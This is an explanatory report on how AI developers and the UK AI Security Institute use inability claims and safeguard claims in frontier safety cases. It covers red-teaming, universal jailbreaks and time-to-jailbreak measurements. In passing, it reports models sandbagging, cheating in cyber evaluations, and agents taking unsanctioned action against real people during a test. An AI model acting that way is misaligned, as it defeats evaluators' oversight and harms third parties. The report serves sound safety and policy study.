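# How frontier AI safety frameworks and safety-case templates weigh inability claims against safeguard claims

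## What is the difference between an inability claim and a safeguard claim?

Frontier AI safety frameworks are documents in which developers of the most capable AI models set out which catastrophic harms they test for, how capable a model may become before it needs extra protection, and what that protection should be. The best-documented of these harms is misuse for biological and chemical weapons. Before releasing a model, a developer needs some reason to think it will not help anyone cause such a harm, and can offer either an inability claim or a safeguard claim.

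An inability claim is a claim that the model cannot cause the harm or materially enable it, even without protections and with its full capability drawn out. A safeguard claim is a claim that a capable model is acceptable to deploy because protections around or within it keep users from the harmful capability. An inability claim concerns only the model, while a safeguard claim also covers everything the developer has put between the model and the public, including the staff who respond when a filter fails.

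### One invented model

Suppose a company trains a model called Heron and writes a 100-question test of weapons planning. Its outside experts advise that a score above 60 would mean the model could give an amateur real help. The testers use a helpful-only version of Heron, which has no refusals or filters. To draw out everything the model can do, which is called elicitation, they give it search tools, try many styles of prompt and train it further on worked answers. Heron scores 25, well below the threshold, so the company makes an inability claim.

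The next year's model, Heron 2, scores 85 under the same conditions, so the company has to drop its inability claim. It trains the public version to refuse such questions, adds filters, and pays a team of attackers to try to get the answers anyway. After some weeks the attackers have extracted only fragments, and the company now makes a safeguard claim.

The two public products might both refuse many of the 100 questions, because ordinary chatbots decline such questions whether or not they could answer them well. A public product's score therefore cannot show whether the inability claim or the safeguard claim is true. For this reason, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for capability tests on a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, run at the highest settings and with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps).

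A thief would also gain more by copying Heron 2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, than by copying the first model's. The thief could run Heron 2 without filters and would have the model that scored 85, while the first model would still give poor advice.

### Refusal training, classifiers and access controls

Refusal training changes the model itself, teaching it to decline harmful requests. It is vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or staging a request that get the model to answer anyway. A universal jailbreak works for most questions in a domain, so an attacker who has one does not need a new jailbreak for each question.

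Classifiers are separate AI models that read the conversation. An input classifier checks what the user sends, and an output classifier checks what the model writes back. Anthropic (2026) described its October 2024 plans for output classifiers that update their score as the text appears, so the system can intervene before the answer is finished. Developers also run slower, more powerful classifiers over conversations afterwards. These can catch what the faster ones missed, though by then the user may already have the answer.

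Access controls determine who may use which version of a model, and they can loosen protection as well as tighten it. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a manual vetting process for users with a legitimate need for answers that the real-time classifiers would block. Users who pass get a model without that restriction, so protection then depends on a judgement about those users. OpenAI lists the same idea as "trust-based access", the claim that people given access will not use the model for severe harm.

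### What each claim must establish, and what would refute it

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest early account of an inability argument. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, first lists the ways users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted them. Testing whether a model helps to build a real weapon would be unsafe, so the team then designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real strategies. The model must fail these tasks even after further training aimed at them. The developer must also argue that such training reliably brings out hidden capability, that the model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, and that the red team is roughly as inventive as the people it imitates.

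Any of those steps can fail, and showing that a model lacks a capability is much harder than showing that it has one, which takes only a single demonstration. A better prompt might bring the capability out, or the model might be deliberately underperforming. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Clymer and colleagues propose a safety margin. If a model fails even much easier versions of the task, some measurement error would not change the conclusion. Heron's score of 25, against a danger mark of 60, is much stronger evidence of inability than a 55 would be.

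Passing the proxy tasks undermines an inability claim because it removes the evidence that the model could not help to build a weapon, even though it does not prove that the model could.

In a safeguard claim, the developer concedes that the model has the capability but argues that safeguards prevent its misuse. It must show that the attackers it has in mind cannot bypass the protections reliably enough to get the help they need, that the weights are hard to steal, and that users with exemptions deserve them. A universal jailbreak that works without making the model's answers worse would refute the claim, at least until the developer fixes it. So would theft of the weights or a vetted customer with bad intentions.

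Anthropic assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to cause serious harm, so its report concentrates on universal jailbreaks rather than single leaked answers. The same evidence is much less reassuring if one short exchange could be enough, and Anthropic admits some uncertainty about this. Clymer and colleagues also warn that evaluators may spend less effort looking for jailbreaks than users collectively do after release.

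The two claims also require different remedies when they fail. If a safeguard claim fails because a filter is broken, a developer that still controls its model can repair the filter, sometimes within days. If an inability claim is wrong, the model had the capability all along, so the developer has to add safeguards, change the model or withdraw it. A developer that has published the weights can do none of these for the copies already in circulation.

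### Compared with what, for whom, and through which door

Neither claim means much until someone fixes three things: a baseline, an attacker and a form of access.

Chemistry textbooks and search engines already help people who want to do harm, so the relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much the model improves a person's chance of completing the harmful task compared with what they could have used instead. OpenAI compares its models with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic, in its safeguards report, counts only the harm added relative to a world with the tools available in 2023. Fixing the year matters because, if each new model were compared only with its predecessor, small increases could add up to a large rise in danger without any single comparison showing it.

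Whether either claim holds depends just as much on the attacker. OpenAI's lower weapons threshold covers help for "novices", people with a basic relevant technical background, in making a known threat, while its upper threshold includes helping an expert make a new one. Anthropic's 2025 report considers people with a basic background in science or engineering. A model can help such a person a lot and a specialist hardly at all, so an inability claim may be false for amateurs but true for experts. Safeguard claims tend to hold better for amateurs, because a filter that stops an amateur working alone may not stop a funded team with months to spend on breaking it.

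A person who can only type into a chat window has fewer options than a customer who can train the model further, and a person who has the weights can remove refusals and filters altogether. OpenAI says its testing should reflect these differences in access, for example by including further training if it plans to release the weights. Clymer and colleagues set a higher bar for inability claims by requiring that the model be harmless even if the developer published it and lifted every restriction. Safeguard claims cannot meet that standard and are not expected to.

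### Safety cases, and where the two claims sit in them

Both claims can serve as the core of a safety case, a form of argument borrowed from older industries. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, takes its definition from a British military standard. The standard defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Because the argument covers only that application and environment, a safety case for Heron 2 behind filters does not establish whether Heron 2 would be safe as a free download.

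Clymer and colleagues add to the definition that the developer should estimate the probability of catastrophe during a stated period and show that it is below an acceptable limit, such as 0.1%. They also warn that an evaluator may not notice what the developer leaves out of the case. An inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, raised a similar concern. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that outside experts write an opposing "risk case" and that the evaluator read the two together. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI still treats safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

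The 2024 paper sorts safety arguments into four categories and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond. Under inability, the robber is an infant. The others are:

- **Control:** the system cannot cause a catastrophe given the restrictions on it (the robber is in jail).
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause one but dependably behaves so that it does not (the robber does not steal).
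- **Deference:** credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe (the head of the security firm vouches for the diamond).

Safeguards against misuse span more than one of these categories. Input and output filters count as control, as does monitoring. Refusal training that withstands jailbreaks counts as trustworthiness because it concerns how the model behaves. User vetting is one of the assumptions about deployment that a developer has to justify before the main argument starts. A safeguard claim, as companies use the term, is therefore usually a bundle of claims, and one part can fail without the others failing. The control part has the same structure as an inability argument, but it covers the model and its filters together. The red team tries to get the combined system to help with misuse and fails.

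Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the categories in order as models improved, starting with inability. They rated tests of dangerous capabilities as practical and potentially strong evidence but poor at scaling, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of those capabilities.

The first part of that forecast has held up well. For years companies relied on inability claims. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models' "own limitations" had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, but that this would soon change. The following month, Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards for some of its models. By February 2026, Anthropic said it could no longer argue strongly that the biological risk from a given model was low, although it could not show that the risk was high either (Anthropic, 2026).

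### The four bodies of text

Anthropic wrote its 2025 safeguards report, whose public version has redactions, under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework that dates from September 2023. The version in force in May 2025 allowed either an inability claim or a safeguard claim. Anthropic could deploy a model if it was far enough below the capability thresholds, or if it had passed them and the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections, were in place. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic asks for strong arguments for safety instead of fixed levels.

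OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is also a company's own policy. Its second version, from April 2025, requires an internal safeguards report for models that reach a capability threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from December 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a Safety and Security chapter for the most capable models. Developers choose whether to sign the Code, but the EU AI Act duties it helps them meet are legally binding. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for the EU's rules and for state laws in California and New York.

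AISI has contributed non-binding templates and sketches. Its *Safety Cases* series includes a December 2024 template for an inability argument about cyberattacks and a June 2025 example safety case for safeguards against misuse.

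## How do the UK AI Security Institute's sketches build each argument?

AISI has co-written a worked example of each argument, both about hypothetical systems. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), written with GovAI, shows how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to create unacceptable risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model that would give real help to someone trying to cause harm and argues that its safeguards bring the risk back down. AISI wrote it with Redwood Research (an AI safety non-profit), the research training programme MATS, and MIT. Its first author, Joshua Clymer, also led the 2024 *Safety Cases* paper.

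### A cyber inability argument, claim by claim

Goemans and colleagues begin with the claim that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This claim is too broad to test, so they split it into narrower claims until a test result or an expert's judgement can support each one. They also list "defeaters", reasons a claim could be false despite the evidence for it.

Goemans and colleagues first separate conventional attacks, which use techniques that defenders already understand, from novel attacks that only AI might make possible. A developer can list the conventional attacks and test for them. Nobody can test for an attack that no one has thought of, so for novel attacks the developer instead promises to monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case if something new appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. Even this inability case therefore depends partly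 on what the developer does after release. Goemans and colleagues concede that harm could occur before anyone notices it, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

For the conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models that each combine an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. In the paper's running example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as power or water systems. This attacker might be a data analyst who knows little about security and has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The paper's other tiers of attacker range from people with no technical skill to states that can spend up to $1 billion and several years on one operation. Goemans and colleagues define uplift as help that lets an attacker perform like someone from a higher tier. The developer must therefore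 show that the AI model cannot make the data analyst as effective as an "apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional security experience.

The developer must test at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a model too weak for the simplest harmful attacks is probably too weak for harder ones. This saves a great deal of work, but it assumes that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for models, which may not hold for a model with very uneven skills. Goemans and colleagues also raise the concern that governments keep some attack methods secret, and they suggest working with national cyber authorities to address it.

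Each risk model then needs proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the AI model must find a string of text hidden in a target system. One set tests whether it can discover weaknesses and another whether it can exploit them. The developer sets a pass mark for each, based on how well attackers of different tiers would do. If the AI model stays below the apprentice's mark on both sets, the developer concludes that it cannot raise the data analyst to apprentice level.

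The same tasks can give different results in different settings. In a human uplift experiment, volunteers attempt the tasks with the model's help. In an automated evaluation, the model attempts them itself as an agent, sometimes with hints from a person. Goemans and colleagues want evidence that the chosen settings fit the risk model, because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that outperforms the attacker.

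Finally, the developer reports the scores and argues that the testers did not miss any capability. Testers might miss one by not trying hard enough. For the most demanding risk models, Goemans and colleagues ask for the best known elicitation methods, repeated until extra effort yields little. They also want independent reviewers to read the transcripts. Even then, a state might have private data on software flaws and use it to train the model better than the testers could. Testers might also miss a capability because the model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described some models sandbagging when told to, although AISI had not seen any model do so unprompted in its test runs.

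### The weakest link is between a score and an attacker

To interpret a score of 30%, the developer needs to know what the data analyst and the apprentice would score with only an internet search. Goemans and colleagues would ideally measure this by experiment, but they warn that volunteers may not share a real attacker's motives or constraints. They also concede that the shortage of reliable human data makes an inability case less credible.

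Elicitation might seem just as weak, since AISI's results show how much it matters. AISI spent two weeks working on the software around one leading model and raised the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. In 2026 AISI reported that raising the usual cap on computing power during a test changes both a model's measured capability and how fast the most capable models appear to improve. It also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating may inflate a score and sandbagging lowers it, and either way the score no longer measures the skill.

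The template includes a safety margin in the pass mark to account for capability that testing misses. But a developer can only know the margin is wide enough if it knows which scores correspond to real danger. An error in the human baseline therefore also weakens the protection against poor elicitation.

Goemans and colleagues say the main difficulty is that nobody can show that the list of risk models is complete, or say how many test settings are enough. They also admit that the template treats every claim as either true or false. In practice a developer would have some degree of confidence in each claim, and the doubts add up. If an argument needs six independent claims and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all six are true is about 53%.

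The inability argument in the cyber example has quickly become harder to make. According to AISI, the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and about half of them two years later. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete any tasks that usually require more than ten years' experience. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos in three of ten. No earlier model had finished it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that AISI's simulations lacked some real-world defences, including staff who respond to attacks. A developer could still argue that such a model cannot breach well-defended targets, but it would struggle to show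 that the model cannot raise a data analyst to apprentice level.

AISI expects the same structure to work in other fields. In biology, there is now some evidence on how a model's scores relate to what people can do with its help, and it does not support an inability claim. AISI compared non-experts who used frontier models to write a laboratory protocol with a group who had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI also reports that novices with access to a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, which matters because writing a feasible protocol does not show that someone can carry it out.

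AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* says that inability arguments are good for systems with low enough capability, but that confidence in them should fall as test results approach a danger threshold. For more capable systems, AISI expects developers to argue from safeguards as well.

### Measuring safeguards by the time they cost an attacker

AISI set out how to test safeguards in February 2025. In the five steps of AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a developer:

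1. states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop;
2. lists the safeguards it plans to use, including those that control access and those that keep the others working over time;
3. gathers evidence that they work, with third parties either producing or checking some of it;
4. plans regular reassessment, because attackers will find new jailbreaks;
5. decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and ideally shows its reasoning to outsiders.

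The steps do not cover theft of the model's weights. They also do not specify how much evidence is enough, a gap that Clymer and colleagues try to fill in their 2025 paper.

Their hypothetical developer uses refusal training, and classifiers on inputs and outputs. It also checks users' identities, bans people who keep making suspicious requests, and pays for reports of jailbreaks. Every 24 hours it retrains the system against newly discovered attacks. The attacker is a novice, meaning one person with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The threat is generic in most of the paper, though some of the evidence concerns novices trying to develop pathogens.

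Threat experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps an attacker would need help with. They keep it from the staff who build the safeguards, so that nobody can tune the safeguards to the test. A red team then tries to get the model to answer the requests. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give). For each red-teamer, this produces a curve showing how many requests they got fulfilled after a given time spent evading the safeguards.

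Bans complicate the measurement because a red-teamer whose account is repeatedly banned spends less time looking for jailbreaks. So the developer leaves the accounts open, tells red-teamers when a ban would have happened, and adds a time penalty. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust that time to account for illegal methods the team cannot try.

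The argument depends on a red team at least as capable as the attackers it represents. Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors for their record of breaking safeguards, pay them bonuses for success, and make sure they own no shares in the company. The red team may look up jailbreaks online, buy them, and attempt the requests in any order. Real attackers would have to make the requests in the order their project requires, so the test is stricter than a real attack in this respect.

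### Turning lost time into expected harm

Sometimes the red team's result settles the matter. If finding a jailbreak takes longer than the model's answers would save, few attackers would bother. For less obvious cases, Clymer and colleagues offer an "uplift model", a calculation of how much harm per year the protected assistant adds. It compares a world without the assistant ("none"), a world with the unprotected assistant ("pre") and a world with the protected one ("post"). The risk in each world is:

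R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts per year and *D* the expected damage from a successful one. The function *p(t)* is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time *t* on it, and *f(t)* describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. The integral gives the average chance of success per attempt. The uplift is the difference between two of these risks:

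U = R(post) − R(none)

Safeguards enter through *p(t)*. An attacker who needs answers to *r* requests, and would make *Q* requests a day of an unprotected model, would take *r/Q* days. With safeguards in place, the attacker also spends *E(r)* days evading them, and only then has the same chance of success:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose a longer round of red-teaming on Heron 2, the invented model from the previous section, finds that an attacker needs two days to get each answer past the safeguards. All the values below are invented, and *E(r)* is fixed, whereas in the paper it can vary at random.

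| Input | Source | Value for Heron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year, *a* | Threat experts | 10 |
| Damage per success, *D* | Threat experts | £1 billion |
| Time attackers will spend, *f(t)* | Threat experts | 60% spend 30 days, 30% spend 90, 10% spend 270 |
| Chance of success with no assistant | Threat experts | 0%, 0.5% and 3% after 30, 90 and 270 days |
| Chance of success with unprotected Heron 2 | Threat experts, using capability tests | 1%, 5% and 20% after 30, 90 and 270 days |
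| Requests per day to an unprotected model, *Q* | Threat experts, using capability tests | 1 |
| Evasion time, *E(r)* | Red team | 2 days per request |

An attacker who works for 90 days spends 60 of them on evasion and gets 30 days' worth of help. The chance of success is therefore 1%, compared with 5% for 90 days with the unprotected model. After 270 days, it is 5% instead of 20%. An attacker who gives up after 30 days gets only ten days' worth of help, and Clymer and colleagues assume that no novice succeeds in under two weeks, so the chance is zero.

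Averaged over all attackers, the chance of success per attempt is 0.45% without Heron 2, 4.1% with the unprotected version and 0.8% with the protected one. If attackers make ten attempts a year and each success causes £1 billion of damage, the expected annual damage is £45 million, £410 million and £80 million respectively. The protected version therefore adds £35 million a year, compared with £365 million for the unprotected one. If the company's limit on added damage is £50 million a year, it can release the protected version.

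Now suppose the capability tests were wrong, and the unprotected model doubles every chance of success in that row of the table. The red team's finding is still two days per request. But the protected model's average chance of success rises to 1.6%, its added damage rises to £115 million, and the company should not have released it. With these numbers, underestimating the model's capability by a fifth would be enough to exceed the limit.

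Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They list six assumptions and say that some are false, though a developer can choose conservative numbers. The assumption that the number of attempts stays fixed is especially doubtful. The formula uses the same *a* with and without the assistant, but more people might try if the assistant makes success more likely. Clymer and colleagues also assume that attackers would make the same requests of the protected model in the same order, only more slowly.

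The approach suits harms that take weeks of work and many questions to the model. Clymer and colleagues say their case is hard to justify where a few answers would be enough to enable the harm, and they leave open how to handle threats that unfold too fast for a developer to respond.

### Responding when a safeguard fails

A release decision based on this calculation can go out of date the next day, when thousands of users start looking for jailbreaks and sharing them. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask the developer to keep the red team working throughout deployment and feed each new result into the uplift model. When the uplift model predicts that risk will pass the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

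They chose one month arbitrarily and test it with a simulation. Attackers start their projects at random times, and then a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Each attacker keeps their progress and continues at the speed the unprotected model allows. Someone 90 days into a project with Heron 2 would have the progress of a 30-day user and carry on from there at full speed.

Risk rises gradually after the jailbreak because projects take time to finish. In the paper's example run, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, so a developer that acts within one month is in time. For Heron 2, the added damage would climb from £35 million a year towards £365 million if the company did nothing. The three-month delay depends on the example's settings, and there would be no such delay with a model that could help a novice finish a project in days.

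This part of the argument depends on the developer's behaviour as much as on its technology. Goemans and colleagues listed commercial pressure against withdrawing a model as one way their own safety case could fail, and the same pressure applies here. A safety case can include the developer's promise to restrict access within a month, but outsiders cannot test that promise until the developer has to act on it.

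### The capability claims inside the safeguard case

Before the safeguard case begins, capability tests must establish that the assistant gives meaningful help when it has no safeguards. The test results are also used in two rows of the Heron 2 table, and they define what counts as a full answer when graders score the red team.

The written argument also contains inability claims. One of its main branches is the claim that the assistant cannot raise risk above the limit except through the one pathway the safeguards cover. The only evidence offered for this is expert assessment of the capability tests. If the developer has studied whether the model helps with one kind of weapon and it turns out to help with another, good red-team results would be irrelevant.

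Another branch has to show that the model behaves in tests as it would in use. Clymer and colleagues rely on two claims about the models of early 2025: that the assistant cannot cause large-scale harm on its own, and that language models do not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The incident does not show that a model can cause a catastrophe alone, but a developer writing this safety case today would need fresh evidence for the first claim.

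AISI anticipated this overlap when it published the cyber template, saying that arguments from safeguards would usually rest on some claims about inability. Its example was that the system must not be capable enough to cause harm intentionally. A developer that underestimates its model's capabilities will put too much confidence in its inability claim, and if it then relies on safeguards instead, it will carry the same underestimate into the uplift calculation.

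### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the safeguard case as one path among several. A developer could instead use capability tests and threat modelling to argue that the model is acceptable without safeguards, or point to society's resilience, for instance if defenders have already strengthened the infrastructure that attackers would target. AISI does not rank the inability and safeguard arguments or say at what capability a developer must switch from the first to the second.

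Neither paper fixes the acceptable level of risk. Goemans and colleagues assume an outside body has already set it after weighing the system's benefits. At the time, AISI referred to work on thresholds that governments had agreed to do together after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The safeguards paper leaves the limit as a variable, *T*. The developer turns a phrase such as "high risk" in its own framework into a number, then tries to show that safeguards make a capable model no riskier than a less capable one without them. Whoever sets the capability thresholds therefore also determines how good the safeguards have to be.

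The two papers disagree about whether such a number is worth having. Goemans and colleagues state their limit in words because they think nobody can reliably evaluate a numerical one yet and that a figure would suggest more rigour than exists. Clymer and colleagues argue that an uncertain model is generally better than none. The Heron 2 example gives some support to both views. The calculation shows which inputs matter and how an error in one spreads, but the final figure of £35 million is only as reliable as the experts' guesses about attackers nobody has observed.

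### How long safeguards have held in AISI's tests

AISI also works with the leading companies to attack real safeguards, and by December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak for each system it had tested. According to AISI, the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

Breaking the safeguards of some models now takes much more effort. AISI compared the biological misuse safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. An expert broke the earlier model's safeguards in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later model's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

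Progress has been much less even across subjects and companies. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, described one model that resisted jailbreaks for about five hours on biological misuse requests but only about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Among recent models from different developers, some were jailbroken in about 30 minutes and others in about five hours. Open-weight models did much worse.

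More capable models have not proved much harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found almost no correlation between a model's score on a standard science benchmark and its resistance to attack, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation. AISI attributes improvements in resistance to the money and work that companies have put into defences. A developer therefore cannot assume that its safeguards will grow stronger as its models become more capable.

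Seven hours is a long time for a red team, but it would protect little in the uplift model because an attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak only once. If evading Heron 2's safeguards took seven hours in total, rather than two days per request, the added damage would be close to the £365 million of the unprotected version. Red-teaming times like AISI's can therefore support a safeguard claim only alongside evidence that novices are much slower than experts and that bans and patches cut off a jailbreak before an attacker can use it for months. Davies himself calls time-to-jailbreak a rough metric. The novice's disadvantage may also shrink, since AISI announced an automated technique in February 2026 that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

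AISI later found similar weaknesses in cybersecurity safeguards. The Decoder reported in 2026 that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch. The security company Penligent writes that OpenAI's documentation for the next model, GPT-5.6, describes universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of AISI's testing before launch, some developed within hours. OpenAI fixed the attacks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further searching to turn up similar ones.

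The research organisation FAR.AI has measured the cost of an attack in money, which is easier to compare with an attacker's means. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four leading models under identical conditions for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and found that the cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. By comparison, the novice in the safeguards paper has up to $30,000.

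## When do the company frameworks stop accepting an inability claim?

AISI does not specify when a developer should switch from an inability claim to a safeguard claim. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a procedure for deciding this, and in 2025 they placed the burden of proof differently. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, Anthropic had to show that a model was safely below a threshold. If it did not, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. OpenAI leaves the decision to a committee, which weighs the evidence on both sides.

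### Anthropic's either-or rule

Policy 2.2 allows Anthropic to deploy a model in two cases. In the first, the model is sufficiently far from every capability threshold, so the ordinary ASL-2 protections are enough. In the second, the model is past a threshold, but Anthropic has put the stricter ASL-3 safeguards in place and confirmed that the model is far enough from the next set of thresholds. The second case therefore also includes an inability claim, about a higher level of danger. For biological and chemical weapons, the lower threshold is significant help for people with a basic technical background, and the higher one is substantial help for a state weapons programme.

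To decide whether a model needs a full assessment, Anthropic first checks whether it is notably more capable than the last one it fully assessed. A model meets this test after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or after six months' worth of new fine-tuning and elicitation methods. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, can also order a full assessment.

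The full assessment asks whether the model is unlikely to reach a threshold unless someone finds surprisingly good ways to improve it after training. To answer yes, Anthropic has to do four things:

1. **Threat models:** make a compelling case that it has mapped the likeliest and most serious routes to harm, and that no untested route carries substantial risk.
2. **Evaluations:** run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and check that low scores do not come from faults in the tests.
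3. **Elicitation:** show that researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker cannot get sufficiently useful results, even from a version without safety training.
4. **Forecasting:** estimate informally how much further training and elicitation will raise the scores before the next full assessment.

The forecast matters because a customer might fine-tune the model, or a thief might improve a stolen copy, months after the tests. Anthropic leaves some safety margin for this but admits these effects are very difficult to estimate.

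The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the case is good enough. If it is not, Anthropic acts as though the model has passed the threshold. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipates a "substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still cannot rule out that they have passed it. If the ASL-3 safeguards are not ready, Anthropic may use a stopgap that gives the same assurance, such as sending questions in the dangerous field to a weaker model. If no stopgap is adequate, it has to withdraw the model.

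### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's procedure covers any deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report addresses that threshold's risks. OpenAI first runs "scalable evaluations" on every covered model, which are automated tests that serve as proxies for the real capability. For each test, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score that may mean the model has reached the capability threshold.

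The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive might be an attack by human experts, a laboratory study or an outside organisation's assessment. The group advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision.

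The group may accept inability after a low score but does not have to, because it also considers how good the tests were. OpenAI regards one-time elicitation as only a lower bound, so a score below the indicative threshold cannot establish inability by itself. OpenAI says it takes this uncertainty into account but does not say by how much. Its procedure for deciding on thresholds also has no equivalent of Anthropic's default, which counts unresolved doubt as a crossing.

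If a model looks likely to cross a capability threshold, OpenAI starts work on safeguards before formally deciding whether it has. This makes it easier to conclude that the model has crossed, since the protections may already exist by then.

### OpenAI accepts inability for o3 and o4-mini

The models o3 and o4-mini, released on 16 April 2025, were the first to go through this procedure. The Safety Advisory Group decided that neither reached the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. The models' system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, gives the results behind the first two decisions.

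| Test | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about planning a biological threat | None | Helpful-only versions of both models scored above 20% in every category |
| 350 questions on solving problems in virology experiments | Average of 40% | Both models scored higher, as the older GPT-4o had |
| 108 questions on correcting faulty laboratory procedures | PhD scientists' median of 42% and consensus score of 54% | No version reached 54%, and only the helpful-only o3 with web browsing beat 42% |
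| Questions on know-how that people usually learn at the bench | PhD experts' 80th percentile of 63% and consensus score of 80% | Both models beat 63%, and neither beat 80% |
| Professional-level hacking exercises, with 12 attempts at each | None | o3 solved 59% and o4-mini 41% |
| Simulated attack on a small online retailer | None | Neither model succeeded alone or with hints, but both did when given part of the solution in code |

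These scores are far from showing that the models are harmless. On the bench know-how test, o3 and o4-mini outscored most individual PhD experts, but not the experts' combined answers. OpenAI (2025) also concluded that the models could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat, but considered this risk limited because such experts already know a great deal. Its High threshold concerns novices. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices and expected models to cross the threshold soon.

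The cyber evidence was stronger. The retailer exercise required a model to navigate a network on its own and combine several known techniques, and both models failed when they weren't given code. In separate tests, the security company Pattern Labs found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. It judged that o3 would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help.

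Because the Safety Advisory Group accepted the inability claim, OpenAI did not have to write a safeguards report, although it applied some protections anyway. A model on the cusp of the threshold would have been harder, but not impossible, to release under Anthropic's rule, which takes later improvement into account. If Anthropic finds a model "just barely below" a threshold, a footnote in Policy 2.2 lets the Responsible Scaling Officer limit further training until the ASL-3 measures are ready.

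### Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and the precautionary step

A month later Anthropic faced a similar decision and chose differently. It had released its previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under ASL-2, although the model had improved on some biological weapons tests. Anthropic decided to prepare ASL-3 for its next most advanced model, partly to gain experience with the safeguards before it needed them.

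Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the reasons for applying these protections to Claude Opus 4. The model did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring a virus. It gave more worrying answers to expert red-teamers, and some outside testers said it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. It was also better at using tools and at multi-step tasks. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 improved only modestly and did not approach the threshold. Because these findings compare models with each other and are described in words, readers cannot tell how close Opus 4 came to the level of real danger.

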